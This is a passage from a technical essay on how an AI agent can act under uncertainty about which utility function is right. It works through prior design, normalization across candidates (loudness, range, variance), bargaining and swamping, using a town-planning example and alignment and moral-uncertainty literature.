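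The agent's model of the world can also change. In Soares's example, programmers who think in terms of atoms train a system to make diamond, labeling outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later develops a better model of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it looks for atoms among the basic objects, it finds none, and every outcome in its best model scores the same. Its choices then depend on the tiny remaining probability that it lives in a universe with fundamental carbon atoms hidden somewhere. It should conclude that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms, but Soares knew of no reliable method to make it do so.

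This failure is easy to miss in a prior over several candidates. If a change of model makes C give every option the same score, C keeps its probability of one third but no longer affects the choice. The agent goes back to building the mixed site, as if the designer had left C out.

Some concepts are guaranteed to survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variables must account for everything that the observables have in common. One agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's may be, if and only if two conditions hold:

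- Mediation: once we know the variable, each observable gives no further information about the others.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from any one of the observables alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured from either one, and nothing else connects their molecules. Redundancy is necessary because the other agent could use any single observable as her hidden variable, so a concept that must be recoverable from whatever she uses must be recoverable from each observable alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do. This suggests stating candidate utility functions in terms of things like water levels, which leave traces in many places. That won't help with every value, because many sets of observables have no such variable, and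 the concepts that translate may not include what people care about.

Even a prior that includes every computable utility function excludes some preferences about infinite futures. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against requiring a utility function to be a computable function of complete physical worlds. His example is a button worth 10 if someone ever pushes it and −10 if nobody ever does. A program can read the history day by day and return 10 when it finds a push, but if nobody pushes the button, it searches forever and never returns −10. The same problem excludes everyday wishes of this form, such as wanting the town never to flood again.

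Demski's alternative, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, gives values directly to events. The value of an event is the average value of the more specific events that make it up, weighted by their probabilities. Instead of evaluating a whole world, the agent only needs a probability that someone will eventually push the button, which it lowers each day that nobody does. In a review of the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that a good theory shouldn't tie values to fundamental physics, but objects that the proposal doesn't explain how an agent would form its propositions or revise their values. She also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities.

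Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, from rewards to general utility functions over the whole history of its actions and observations. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. Without that condition, an agent could receive utility 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best.

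They also find that a candidate utility function may need to assign utilities to histories that break off. Some of the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions partway, and Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of this. Either the agent dies, or it doesn't know what comes next and assumes the worst. The choice of interpretation can change which action is best. In their example, an agent earns 1 or 2 points at each step, with the first step weighted by one half and each later step weighted half as much as the one before. Choosing 2 carries an even chance that the predictions stop before the points arrive. If the agent dies when they stop, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, less than the 1 from always choosing 1. If the agent instead assumes the worst that can follow, which is 1 point per step, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance alone doesn't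 justify assuming the worst.

In Dewey's formula every history ends at some final moment, so the town can avoid these difficulties by planning for, say, a hundred years. Making later years count for less and less also helps. But both methods exclude utility functions that give the distant future full weight, and that is a moral choice, even if the designer makes it for mathematical convenience.

### Noticing what the evidence leaves open

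No designer will think of everything, so Soares wants the agent to notice when its evidence covers too little and to ask, an approach called ambiguity identification. He illustrates it with a well-known parable about a program that learns to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It does very well until someone tries new pictures. The photographers had taken the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and those of tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. A better learner would have noticed that it had never seen a picture of a tank in sunshine and asked how to label such a picture.

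*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, answers when they agree, and asks a person when they disagree. Under the right conditions, it makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions. However, one of the hypotheses must be correct, and efficient methods exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few features. The paper mentions a variant that tolerates some misspecification, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

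An agent that has only A and B would therefore ask whether nature matters more than homes. It would never ask about floods, because flooding makes no difference under either candidate. Giving C even a small probability gives the agent a reason to ask about them. If C has a probability of 0.01, a call to the river authority that would settle whether C is right is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, compared with nothing if C had a probability of zero. The 0.9 is the gain from switching from a mixed site worth 0.1 to a park worth 1 if C is right. The call's expected value is small, but a phone call also takes little effort.

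An agent with a very wide pool of utility functions can instead spend too long on irrelevant questions. Soares imagines one that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether happy-looking things need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. To know which questions people would find silly, the agent would already need to know a good deal about what they value. The answer also depends on the situation, since differences in elevation matter on a flood plain.

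### A candidate for "none of the above"

The designer could also reserve some probability for the possibility that every candidate on the list is wrong. She would then have to specify how probable the evidence is in that case, so that the agent can apply Bayes' rule, and what utilities to assign in that case, so that the agent can take it into account when choosing actions.

A natural choice is for the "none of the above" entry to treat every sequence of survey results as equally probable. Suppose this entry starts with probability 0.1, A and B start with 0.45 each, and 54 of a hundred surveys favour nature. A predicts that three in four will, so these results are about 22,000 times as probable under "none of the above" as under A, and the entry's probability rises to more than 99.9 percent. Without the entry, the same surveys made the agent almost certain of A.

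The "none of the above" entry doesn't catch every omission. Suppose C is right, and residents who fear floods tick "nature" because the survey doesn't mention water. After ten surveys in a row for nature, the odds of A against "none of the above" have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The entry gains probability when every listed candidate predicts the evidence poorly, but loses it when a wrong candidate predicts well.

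The utilities for "none of the above" are harder to choose. If the entry gives every option the same number, it has no effect on the decision. Even if its probability were 99.9 percent, the agent would still build whatever scores best under A and B. Assuming the worst doesn't help, because if any function could be right, the worst case is equally bad for every option. The designer could instead make the entry favour caution. Suppose leaving the plot empty for a year is worth 0.4 under both A and B, while "none of the above" gives 1 to waiting and 0 to building anything. If A and B are still equally likely, the agent waits once the entry's probability passes 0.2. But this treats waiting as safe, which it isn't if families need homes before winter.

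The entry is more useful as a warning than as a candidate utility function. When its probability gets high, the agent should stop and call someone who can extend the list. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that an ideal learner would flag its predictions when none of its hypotheses fits the world well.

### Whether human values fit a utility function at all

A larger pool of utility functions doesn't help if no utility function can represent a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete because people value things that have no common measure. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom may find neither better, but also not find them equally good. If Ruth, the resident from earlier, thought the park and the housing were equally good, adding one bench to the park would make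 her choose it. If she still can't choose, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which no single utility function can represent. Li cites two experiments in which roughly half the participants chose in ways that don't fit the standard models of rational preference.

Defenders of completeness reply that gaps in a person's preferences leave them open to exploitation. Ruth, who has been promised the park with a bench, might swap it for housing, since she doesn't prefer either. She might then swap the housing for a park without a bench, which is worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. This seems logically right to me, though it requires her to remember what she has refused.

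A prior over ordinary utility functions doesn't represent the gap in Ruth's preferences either. The agent averages the candidates into one number for each option, so it always has a ranking, even where Ruth has none. A candidate could instead be a set of utility functions. Ruth then prefers one option to another only if every function in her set ranks it higher. If her set contains A and B, she has no preference among the three plans.

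An agent can still use such a candidate. Suppose it gives a probability of one half to Ruth's set and one half to C, and works out the averages once for each member of the set:

| | Park | Mixed site | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using A for Ruth's set | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Using B for Ruth's set | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The park is best in one row and ties for best in the other, so the agent can build it without deciding a question that Ruth hasn't decided. Without C, the two rows would have different best options, and the agent would need another rule, such as asking her or choosing a compromise. Larger sets of utility functions describe people more accurately but leave more decisions unresolved.

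Other defenders accept that a utility function doesn't fit people's preferences exactly. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so a utility function is a reasonable compromise. The same commenter suggests treating an inconsistent person as several agents and combining their utilities, as one would for several people. Another participant in the discussion gives an example of how a compromise can go wrong. He loves his children and likes chocolate, but he is sometimes fed up with his children and almost never with chocolate. A method that trusted his most consistent preferences would rank chocolate above his children.

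De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has a different complaint: a utility function records how much a person values things but not why. Miriam values a vaccination because she values not having the flu. On his account, the value of an outcome *o* is its value for its own sake, *r(o)*, plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes:

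$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

If the flu would lower Miriam's utility by 10 and vaccination cuts her risk of catching it from 0.3 to 0.1, vaccination is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. Because the values of outcomes are connected in this way, we can predict how people value outcomes that nobody has faced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although they have never met, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values.

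This is more advice about writing utility functions than an objection to them. The designer can assign utilities to what people value for its own sake and let the agent work out the rest from its model of the world. That would have helped with the missing candidate in the town. If homes matter because they keep families safe and dry, then housing on a flood plain was never worth 1 under candidate B. A designer who had asked why homes matter might have found this problem without thinking of C.

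Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and align AI systems not with anyone's preferences but with standards that the people affected negotiate to suit each system's social role. But they grant that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a narrow task, so a utility function can describe what they want there. Deciding how to use one plot may be such a task. Running the whole town is much less likely to be one, and a designer who reuses the plot's prior for the town would need to reconsider both the candidates and their form.

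## Putting the candidates on one scale

So far each candidate utility function has run from 0 to 1, but nothing about the candidates required that. Multiplying a function by a positive number leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so the designer could write candidate B (homes) with the numbers 0, 2.1 and 3 instead of 0, 0.7 and 1. With only A and B in the pool, at even odds, this gives:

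| | Park | Mixed site | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (nature) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Candidate B (homes), times 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Expected utility at even odds | 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

The agent now builds housing instead of the mixed site, although neither the probabilities nor anyone's preferences have changed. So "the option with the highest expected utility" has no definite meaning until someone sets the scales.

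### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, work out exactly how the scales enter the decision. In simplified notation, their derivation has five steps:

1. For each candidate *U*, subtract its lowest value from its highest. Call the result scale(*U*). It is 1 for A and 3 for the tripled B.
2. Define a normalised version that runs from 0 to 1: norm(*U*) = (*U* − min *U*) / scale(*U*). A candidate that gives every outcome the same number becomes 0 everywhere.
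3. Turn this around, so that *U* = scale(*U*) × norm(*U*) + min *U*, and substitute it into the expected utility of an action *a*:

$$\sum_U P(U)\,\text{scale}(U)\,E[\text{norm}(U) \mid a] \;+\; \sum_U P(U)\,\min U$$

4. Drop the second sum. It is the same for every action, provided the agent's actions can't affect which candidate is right, so it never changes the ranking.
5. Divide what remains by the total of P(*U*) × scale(*U*) over all candidates. This doesn't change the ranking either, and it makes the weights add up to 1.

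The weight on each normalised candidate is now its loudness:

$$L(U) = \frac{P(U)\,\text{scale}(U)}{\sum_V P(V)\,\text{scale}(V)}$$

Probability times scale is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the tripled B. Dividing each by the total of 2 gives A a loudness of 0.25 and B a loudness of 0.75. With those weights, the park is worth 0.25, the mixed site 0.675 and housing 0.75. A designer would get the same values by leaving both candidates on a scale of 0 to 1 and giving A a probability of 0.25.

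Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that a prior and a choice of scales together carry only as much decision-relevant information as a single prior. A designer with ten candidates seems to choose nine independent probabilities and nine relative scales, but the agent's behavior depends only on nine independent loudnesses, where a candidate's loudness is its probability multiplied by its scale.

Loudness isn't a degree of belief, however. If A and B are equally probable, the residents' survey is equally likely to favour either. An agent that mistook loudness for probability would give a result for nature a chance of only 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so such results would surprise it too often. Evidence still changes loudness ratios the same way it changes odds. A result for nature multiplies both by three, so the ratio of A's loudness to B's goes from 1:3 to 1:1, and the agent builds the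 mixed site.

Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest that the designer may as well choose the loudnesses directly, because people have intuitions about how probable a candidate is but far fewer about how strong its preferences are relative to another's. Comparing strengths is hardest when the target is someone's actual preferences. If we know only how Ruth would rank lotteries, it is meaningless to ask whether she would care twice as much about homes, if homes were what she cared about, as she would about nature, if nature were. It still seems better to write down the probability and the scale separately. The agent needs the probabilities to forecast the survey, and a critic can check whether the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 but can't tell where a loudness of 0.25 came from if it is given alone.

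### A theorem that leaves the weights open

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group should combine its members' preferences. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply it to an agent that is unsure which of several moral theories is right. There are finitely many possible outcomes, and the theorem makes three assumptions:

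- Each theory's ranking of lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The agent's own overall ranking meets them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another under every theory, the agent ranks it at least as high.

It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, plus a constant:

$$U = c_0 + c_1 U_1 + \dots + c_n U_n$$

None of the weights *c*₁ to *c*ₙ is negative. The theorem is a good argument for averaging over candidates, since any rule that can't be written as a weighted sum with non-negative weights breaks one of the assumptions. But every set of non-negative weights satisfies them. In the town's case, the theorem allows the park, the mixed site or housing, depending on the weights, and excludes only such things as a plan that is worse than another under both A and B. Even an agent that follows only its most probable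 theory satisfies the assumptions, because it gives that theory a weight of 1 and the others 0.

The theorem can't separate probabilities from scales either. If the designer has settled on probabilities *p*ᵢ and someone else wants the weights *c*ᵢ, multiplying each utility function by *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ makes the expected utility under *p*ᵢ equal to the sum of the original functions weighted by *c*ᵢ. The theorem does require the agent to use the same weights for all its decisions until it learns something new.

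### Bargaining between candidates

There is a way to choose that needs no common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the candidates as if they were people negotiating and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. The designer names a fallback, which stands for what happens if the negotiators don't agree. The agent then picks the option, or the lottery over options, with the highest value of

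$$\prod_i \left(U_i(a) - d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the value of the fallback under candidate *i* and *p*ᵢ is that candidate's probability. Tripling B multiplies the score of every option by the same number, so the choice stays the same. If the fallback is worth 0 under both A and B, the mixed site scores √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.65, and the park and the housing each score 0. The agent builds the mixed site however the designer writes B.

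Hänni and Popper object that an agent following this rule makes inconsistent choices. Suppose two theories are equally probable and the fallback is worth 0 under both. The agent can bring about an outcome worth 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, an outcome worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, or any lottery between the two. Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss, which maximizes a weighted sum of the two theories' values only if the weights are equal. If the first outcome is instead worth 2 under the first theory, the rule still selects a fair coin toss, but that now maximizes the sum only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first. No single pair of weights explains both choices unless both weights are zero. The agent violates the independence condition because it can prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes.

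How serious this is depends on how much one trusts independence, which Allais's subjects also violate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection by itself. They give an example that should worry a designer more. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to preventing human extinction or to local homeless people. She gives equal probability to total utilitarianism and to common-sense morality:

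| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction prevention | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction prevention | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers the two choices together, with the worst undominated result under each theory as the fallback, Nash's rule selects the second row, which is an excellent compromise. If she considers them one at a time, the rule requires her to toss a coin for each, and she may end up both killing someone and neglecting extinction. An agent that makes thousands of decisions can't consider them all at once, but it wouldn't need to if it used a fixed weighted sum. With equal weights, the sum selects the second row whether Jenny considers the choices together or separately.

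The rule also requires the designer to choose a fallback instead of scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including the worst result under each theory, letting a randomly drawn theory decide, and doing nothing. Suppose the fallback is to leave the plot as a field permanently, which is worth 0.5 under A and 0 under B. The mixed site then improves on the fallback by only 0.1 under A, and the agent prefers a lottery with a 3/8 chance of the park and a 5/8 chance of the mixed site.

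In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of expected value. The journal version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, instead calls it an open question whether bargaining is better than an average over suitably normalised theories. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a bargaining approach that divides resources between theories in proportion to their probabilities, much as some large philanthropists already do. This approach is better suited to an agent dividing a budget than to one making a yes-or-no decision.

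### Normalising by range or by variance

A designer who prefers to keep averaging can set the candidates' scales with a rule. The simplest rule gives every candidate the same difference in utility between its best and worst options, as the town example did from the start. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended this rule as fair to competing moral theories, like giving every voter one vote.

It makes the decision depend on which options the designer counts. Suppose someone adds a toxic waste dump to the list of plans for the plot. It is worth −4 under A and 0 under B, so nobody would choose it. But A now runs from −4 to 1, and squeezing it back into a range of 0 to 1 shrinks the differences between the other three plans:

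| | Park | Mixed site | Housing | Dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, renormalised | 1 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility at even odds | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The agent builds housing because the options include a dump, which it was never going to build. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same problem, using a hopeless grant application as their example. They suggest normalising only over options that no other option beats under every candidate utility function. This excludes the dump, so the agent chooses the mixed site again.

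Range has another defect, which gets worse as the list of options grows. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 percent sure of a utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than saving ten billion lives or worse than condemning ten billion people to agony. She gives the remaining 1 percent to an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. The difference between lying and telling the truth is the full range under the absolutist theory, while a few lives are less than a billionth of the range under the utilitarian one. So under range, Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 percent.

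MacAskill and colleagues propose to equalise variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a theory's numbers from their mean. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one of two extremes, so its variance is large for its range and the rule scales its numbers down. Their more principled argument starts from the fact that a theory that gives every option the same number has no influence on any decision. If we treat a theory's numbers as the coordinates of a point, we can measure its influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. The same rule follows if we instead measure a theory's influence by how much a slight increase in its probability would be expected to improve decisions by that theory's own standard.

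Variance is sensitive to options in a different way, because it can change when the same option is listed more than once. On the town's three plans, A and B have nearly the same standard deviation (0.411 and 0.419), so dividing by them barely changes the relative weights. Suppose A has a probability of 0.35, which is just enough for the agent to choose the mixed site. Then the builder offers the housing in ten colours, and the designer lists each colour as a separate plan. The standard deviations become 0.309 and 0.281, A's share of the total weight falls from 0.354 to 0.329, and the agent builds housing instead.

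To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give every option a size, so that ten colours of housing together count for as much as housing did before. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) sees no reason why these sizes should govern what a person does now if they are credences she held before she learned anything. The fix also fails when someone adds a really new option that is exactly as good as an old one under every theory, because the two together are then bigger than the old one was.

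Whichever statistic the designer uses, she has to decide whether to recompute it for each decision. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively say yes, since nobody can work out the spread of a theory's values over all conceivable options. But Gustafsson shows that an agent that does this can follow a plan that is worse than another available plan under every theory it takes seriously. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and the agent is about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a gamble worth 5 under the more probable theory and 1 under the other, and a safe option worth 4 under both. With only two options, both normalisations turn each theory's better option into 1 and its worse one into 0, so the agent gambles whichever theory becomes more probable. If the first theory is right, it has a 0.6 chance of being the one that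 becomes more probable, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same is true of the second theory. Always taking the safe option would be worth 4 under both.

An agent that gives the two theories equal scales and keeps them avoids the trap. The designer might therefore normalise only once, over a reference list of outcomes. She can't use all possible outcomes, because theories such as total utilitarianism have no best one. Gustafsson objects to tying today's choice to options that are no longer available, but a reference list could serve as a unit of measurement, much as a metal bar once defined the metre. The objection does show that drawing up the list is itself a way of choosing the weights.

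### Comparing stakes directly

Rules such as range and variance normalisation use only the numbers in a utility function and ignore what the numbers represent. MacAskill and colleagues think this loses something important. Suppose one version of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals, at half the value of a human. A world with a hundred humans and eight hundred animals is worth 100 under the first and 500 under the second. Normalising by range scales the 500 down to 100, so a human life is worth a fifth as much merely because animals matter too. It is much more natural to hold the value of a human constant and accept that more is at stake if animals count.

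Sometimes a third theory links the scales of two others. In another of their examples, Abel doesn't know whether pleasure matters, or achievement, or both, but he is sure how to weigh one against the other if both do. He can use that exchange rate to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement does. The town's designer could similarly include a candidate under which both nature and homes have value, and use its exchange rate to set the relative scale of A and B. But if she includes several such candidates with different exchange rates, she has to choose between them.

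Direct comparison fails when the exchange rate between two theories varies across the cases they agree on. Prioritarianism is like utilitarianism but gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Both agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so saving one person seems like a suitable unit. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and the prioritarian values a lifetime at the square root of its length. For a sixteen-year-old who would otherwise die now, the gain is √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism and 9 under utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a sixty-four-year-old, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

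A stable comparison can also lead to absurd results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If an agent treats one unit of average happiness as equal to one unit of total happiness, it adopts the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916 percent sure that only the average matters. If it instead sets the unit using a vastly larger population, the average view determines its choice almost every time.

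Admitting doubt about the scale doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent's choice can depend on which candidate's scale the designer fixes, even when her doubt is symmetrical. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that B's stakes are four times A's and that they are a quarter of A's. If she fixes A's scale at 1, B's averages (4 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.125, A's share of the weight is 0.32, and the agent builds housing. If she fixes B's scale at 1 instead, A's averages 2.125 and the agent builds the park.

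Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes taking all the numbers from one person's desires. Suppose a lottery winner gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, which scores a malaria charity at 1,000 and helping her family at 10, and 0.6 to a theory of family obligation, which scores the charity at 40 and her family at 60. The charity wins by 424 to 40. Makins would have her ask how much she would desire each option supposing that each theory were true. If her answers for the charity and her family were 70 and 50 under the impartial theory, and 20 and 60 under the other, her family would win by 56 to 40. The answers share a scale because they all measure her own desires. But a demanding theory could then have no influence on the choices of a person who cares little about morality. It also isn't clear whose desires to use for an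 agent that acts for a town, and if the designer's are used, she has chosen the weights herself.

### Candidates with enormous stakes

Sensitivity to stakes is often reasonable. People wear seat belts, for example, even though most journeys end safely. Makins calls this sensitivity the other side of swamping, a problem in which a very improbable theory determines the decision because the values it assigns are so large.

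Suppose the designer of the town's prior compares stakes directly and adds candidate D, under which each of the ten million creatures in the soil matters as much as everything at stake under A. Any building would kill them all, so D gives the park 10 million and the other two plans nothing. The designer thinks D is almost certainly wrong and gives it a probability of one in a million. Probability times scale is then 10 for D and about 1 for A and B together, so D has a loudness of 0.91 and the agent builds the park. Lowering D's probability to one in a billion would solve this, but the problem would return if someone suggested a candidate that counts bacteria.

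Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. If he has any credence in a theory that makes lying infinitely wrong, the expected value of lying is minus infinity. He should also have some credence in a theory that makes it infinitely wrong to let the ten people die, so the expected value of not lying is minus infinity too, and he can't compare his options. They reply that infinite payoffs cause the same problem under ordinary uncertainty about the facts, where nobody has a fully satisfactory answer. That is fair, but a designer still has to prevent her agent from failing this way.

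An option's expected utility can be infinite even if every candidate utility function gives it a finite value. Suppose there are infinitely many candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they give the option the values 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each candidate adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit.

De Blanc (2007) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that probabilities that fall faster do little to avoid this in a closely related case, where the agent has one utility function but many hypotheses about the world. The agent gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and that fits what the agent has seen. The probabilities may fall as fast as the designer likes, as long as some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of them. De Blanc proves that if the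 utility function is computable, the expected utility of an untried action converges if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed numbers.

The proof relies on short programs that produce enormous numbers. Suppose all programs are listed in order, and *B*(*n*) is the largest output among those of the first *n* that finish running. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink as fast as *B* grows. If utility is unbounded, there are therefore infinitely many hypotheses for which utility times probability is at least 1 or at most −1, and the expected utility sum doesn't converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If a program can find, for any number, a finite sequence of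 observations that guarantees a utility above that number, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

For an agent with such hypotheses about the world, a single unbounded candidate of this kind makes the whole prior unusable, however small its probability, because the average over candidates includes its expected utility. De Blanc lists several possible solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses or defining utility over something other than perceptions, and says the simplest may be to use bounded functions.

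Bounds guarantee that an average exists, provided all the candidates share the same bound. Their moral drawback is that the value of saving lives can depend on how many people lived good lives long ago. Suppose utility approaches 1 as the number of good lives increases, and past generations have already brought it to 0.999. Saving a million people can then add at most 0.001, though it might have added far more earlier in history. Bounds also don't prevent one candidate from swamping the others. Candidate D is already bounded, at 10 million. To reduce its influence, the designer has to lower its bound to something like A's, which amounts to normalising by range.

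Normalisation does stop D, because putting every candidate on a scale of 0 to 1 reduces D's loudness to about one in a million. But the same step that protects the agent from exaggerated claims would also make it ignore some correct ones, including the view that animals count, if that view were true and the stakes really were higher.

The designer could also tell the agent to ignore any candidate with a probability below, say, one in 100,000. That removes D, but it makes the result depend on how she divides up the list. Candidate C (flood safety) has a probability of 0.01. If she splits it into ten thousand versions that differ only in how they value a centimetre of water, each falls below the threshold and the agent ignores floods. The threshold also means that evidence raising D's probability from just below one in 100,000 to just above it would take D from no influence to almost complete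 control.

Under Nash bargaining, D gains nothing from its large numbers, because rescaling a candidate's utilities doesn't change the result. But a very improbable candidate can still influence the choice. Suppose a candidate with a probability of one in a million values only the toxic dump, which is worth 0 under A and B, and the fallback is worth 0 under all three. Any plan without a chance of the dump scores zero, so the agent chooses a lottery that gives the dump a chance of exactly one in a million, a small risk that few residents would want their town to take.

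All these remedies change the weights, so the designer still has to judge whether the weights are reasonable. Where two candidates clearly share a part, such as the value of a human life, she can hold that part constant. For the others, she can normalise once over a fixed list of realistic outcomes, convert everything to loudness, and look for candidates like D whose loudness is far out of proportion to their probability. She can also check how much the scales affect the decision before debating them. For example, at even odds, the mixed site remains the best plan as long as B's scale is between 4/7 of A's and twice A's.

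## Setting the starting probabilities

The candidates now share a scale, but the agent still needs a probability for each before it sees any evidence. If the pool contains only A (nature) and B (homes), the agent builds the park when A's probability is above 7/11, housing when it is below 1/3, and the mixed site in between. The designer can give all candidates equal probability, favour simple ones, or take the probabilities from data about people, from experts or from a language model.

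### Equal weights

A designer who knows of no reason to favour A over B can give them the same probability. The result depends on how she counts, however. Suppose she notices that caring about nature could mean caring about native species or about all wildlife, and lists these as two candidates that happen to agree about the plot:

| | Park | Mixed site | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A1 (native species) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
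| Candidate A2 (all wildlife) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Candidate B (homes) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Expected utility, one third each | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The agent now builds the park, although the designer has learned nothing about what matters. If she had split B into three versions instead, the agent would have built housing.

She can fix this by dividing the probability between nature and homes first, and then between the versions of each. That works when the versions are clearly alike. But candidate C (flood safety) also assigns higher utility to keeping the low ground open, and it isn't clear whether to group it with A or treat it as a separate candidate. If A, B and C get one third each, the agent builds the park. If A and C share one half and B gets the other, the park and the housing are each worth 0.5 and the mixed site 0.525, so the agent builds the mixed site.

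Continuous pools have the same problem. Suppose each candidate has the form *w*A + (1 − *w*)B, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If the designer spreads the probability evenly over *w*, its average is 0.45 and the agent builds the mixed site. She could just as well describe the same candidates by their exchange rate, *r* = *w*/(1 − *w*), which is the number of units of B that one unit of A is worth and runs from 0 to 9. If she spreads the probability evenly over *r*, the average of *w* is 1 − ln(10)/9, or about 0.74, and the agent builds the park.

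A prior that is even over utility functions may be uneven over behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers reward functions with values drawn uniformly from a fixed range. It proves that every policy (a rule that picks one action for each situation) is optimal for an equal share of these reward functions, but only on average over randomly drawn environments. In a particular environment, some policies can be optimal for more reward functions than others.

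Researchers often use uniform or neutral priors because they have nothing better. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a uniform prior over how altruistic an agent is, and suggests a prior centred on egoism once data support it. It centres its prior for rewards on zero, because assuming that a rarely visited state has no reward is generally safer than assuming that it has one.

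Evidence gradually corrects for arbitrary choices about how to count the candidates. Splitting A in two changed the odds from even to two to one in favour of nature. After one survey in favour of homes, the designer who split A builds the mixed site, while the one who didn't builds housing. After two such surveys, both build housing. But where evidence is scarce, as it often is for moral questions, the way the candidates were counted can decide the outcome.

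### Simplicity

The designer can't give equal probabilities to infinitely many separate candidates, because they would never add up to 1. A simplicity prior avoids this by giving more probability to candidates with shorter descriptions. She writes each candidate *U* as a string of bits in some fixed language, calls the length of the string ℓ(*U*), and sets

$$P(U) \propto 2^{-\ell(U)}$$

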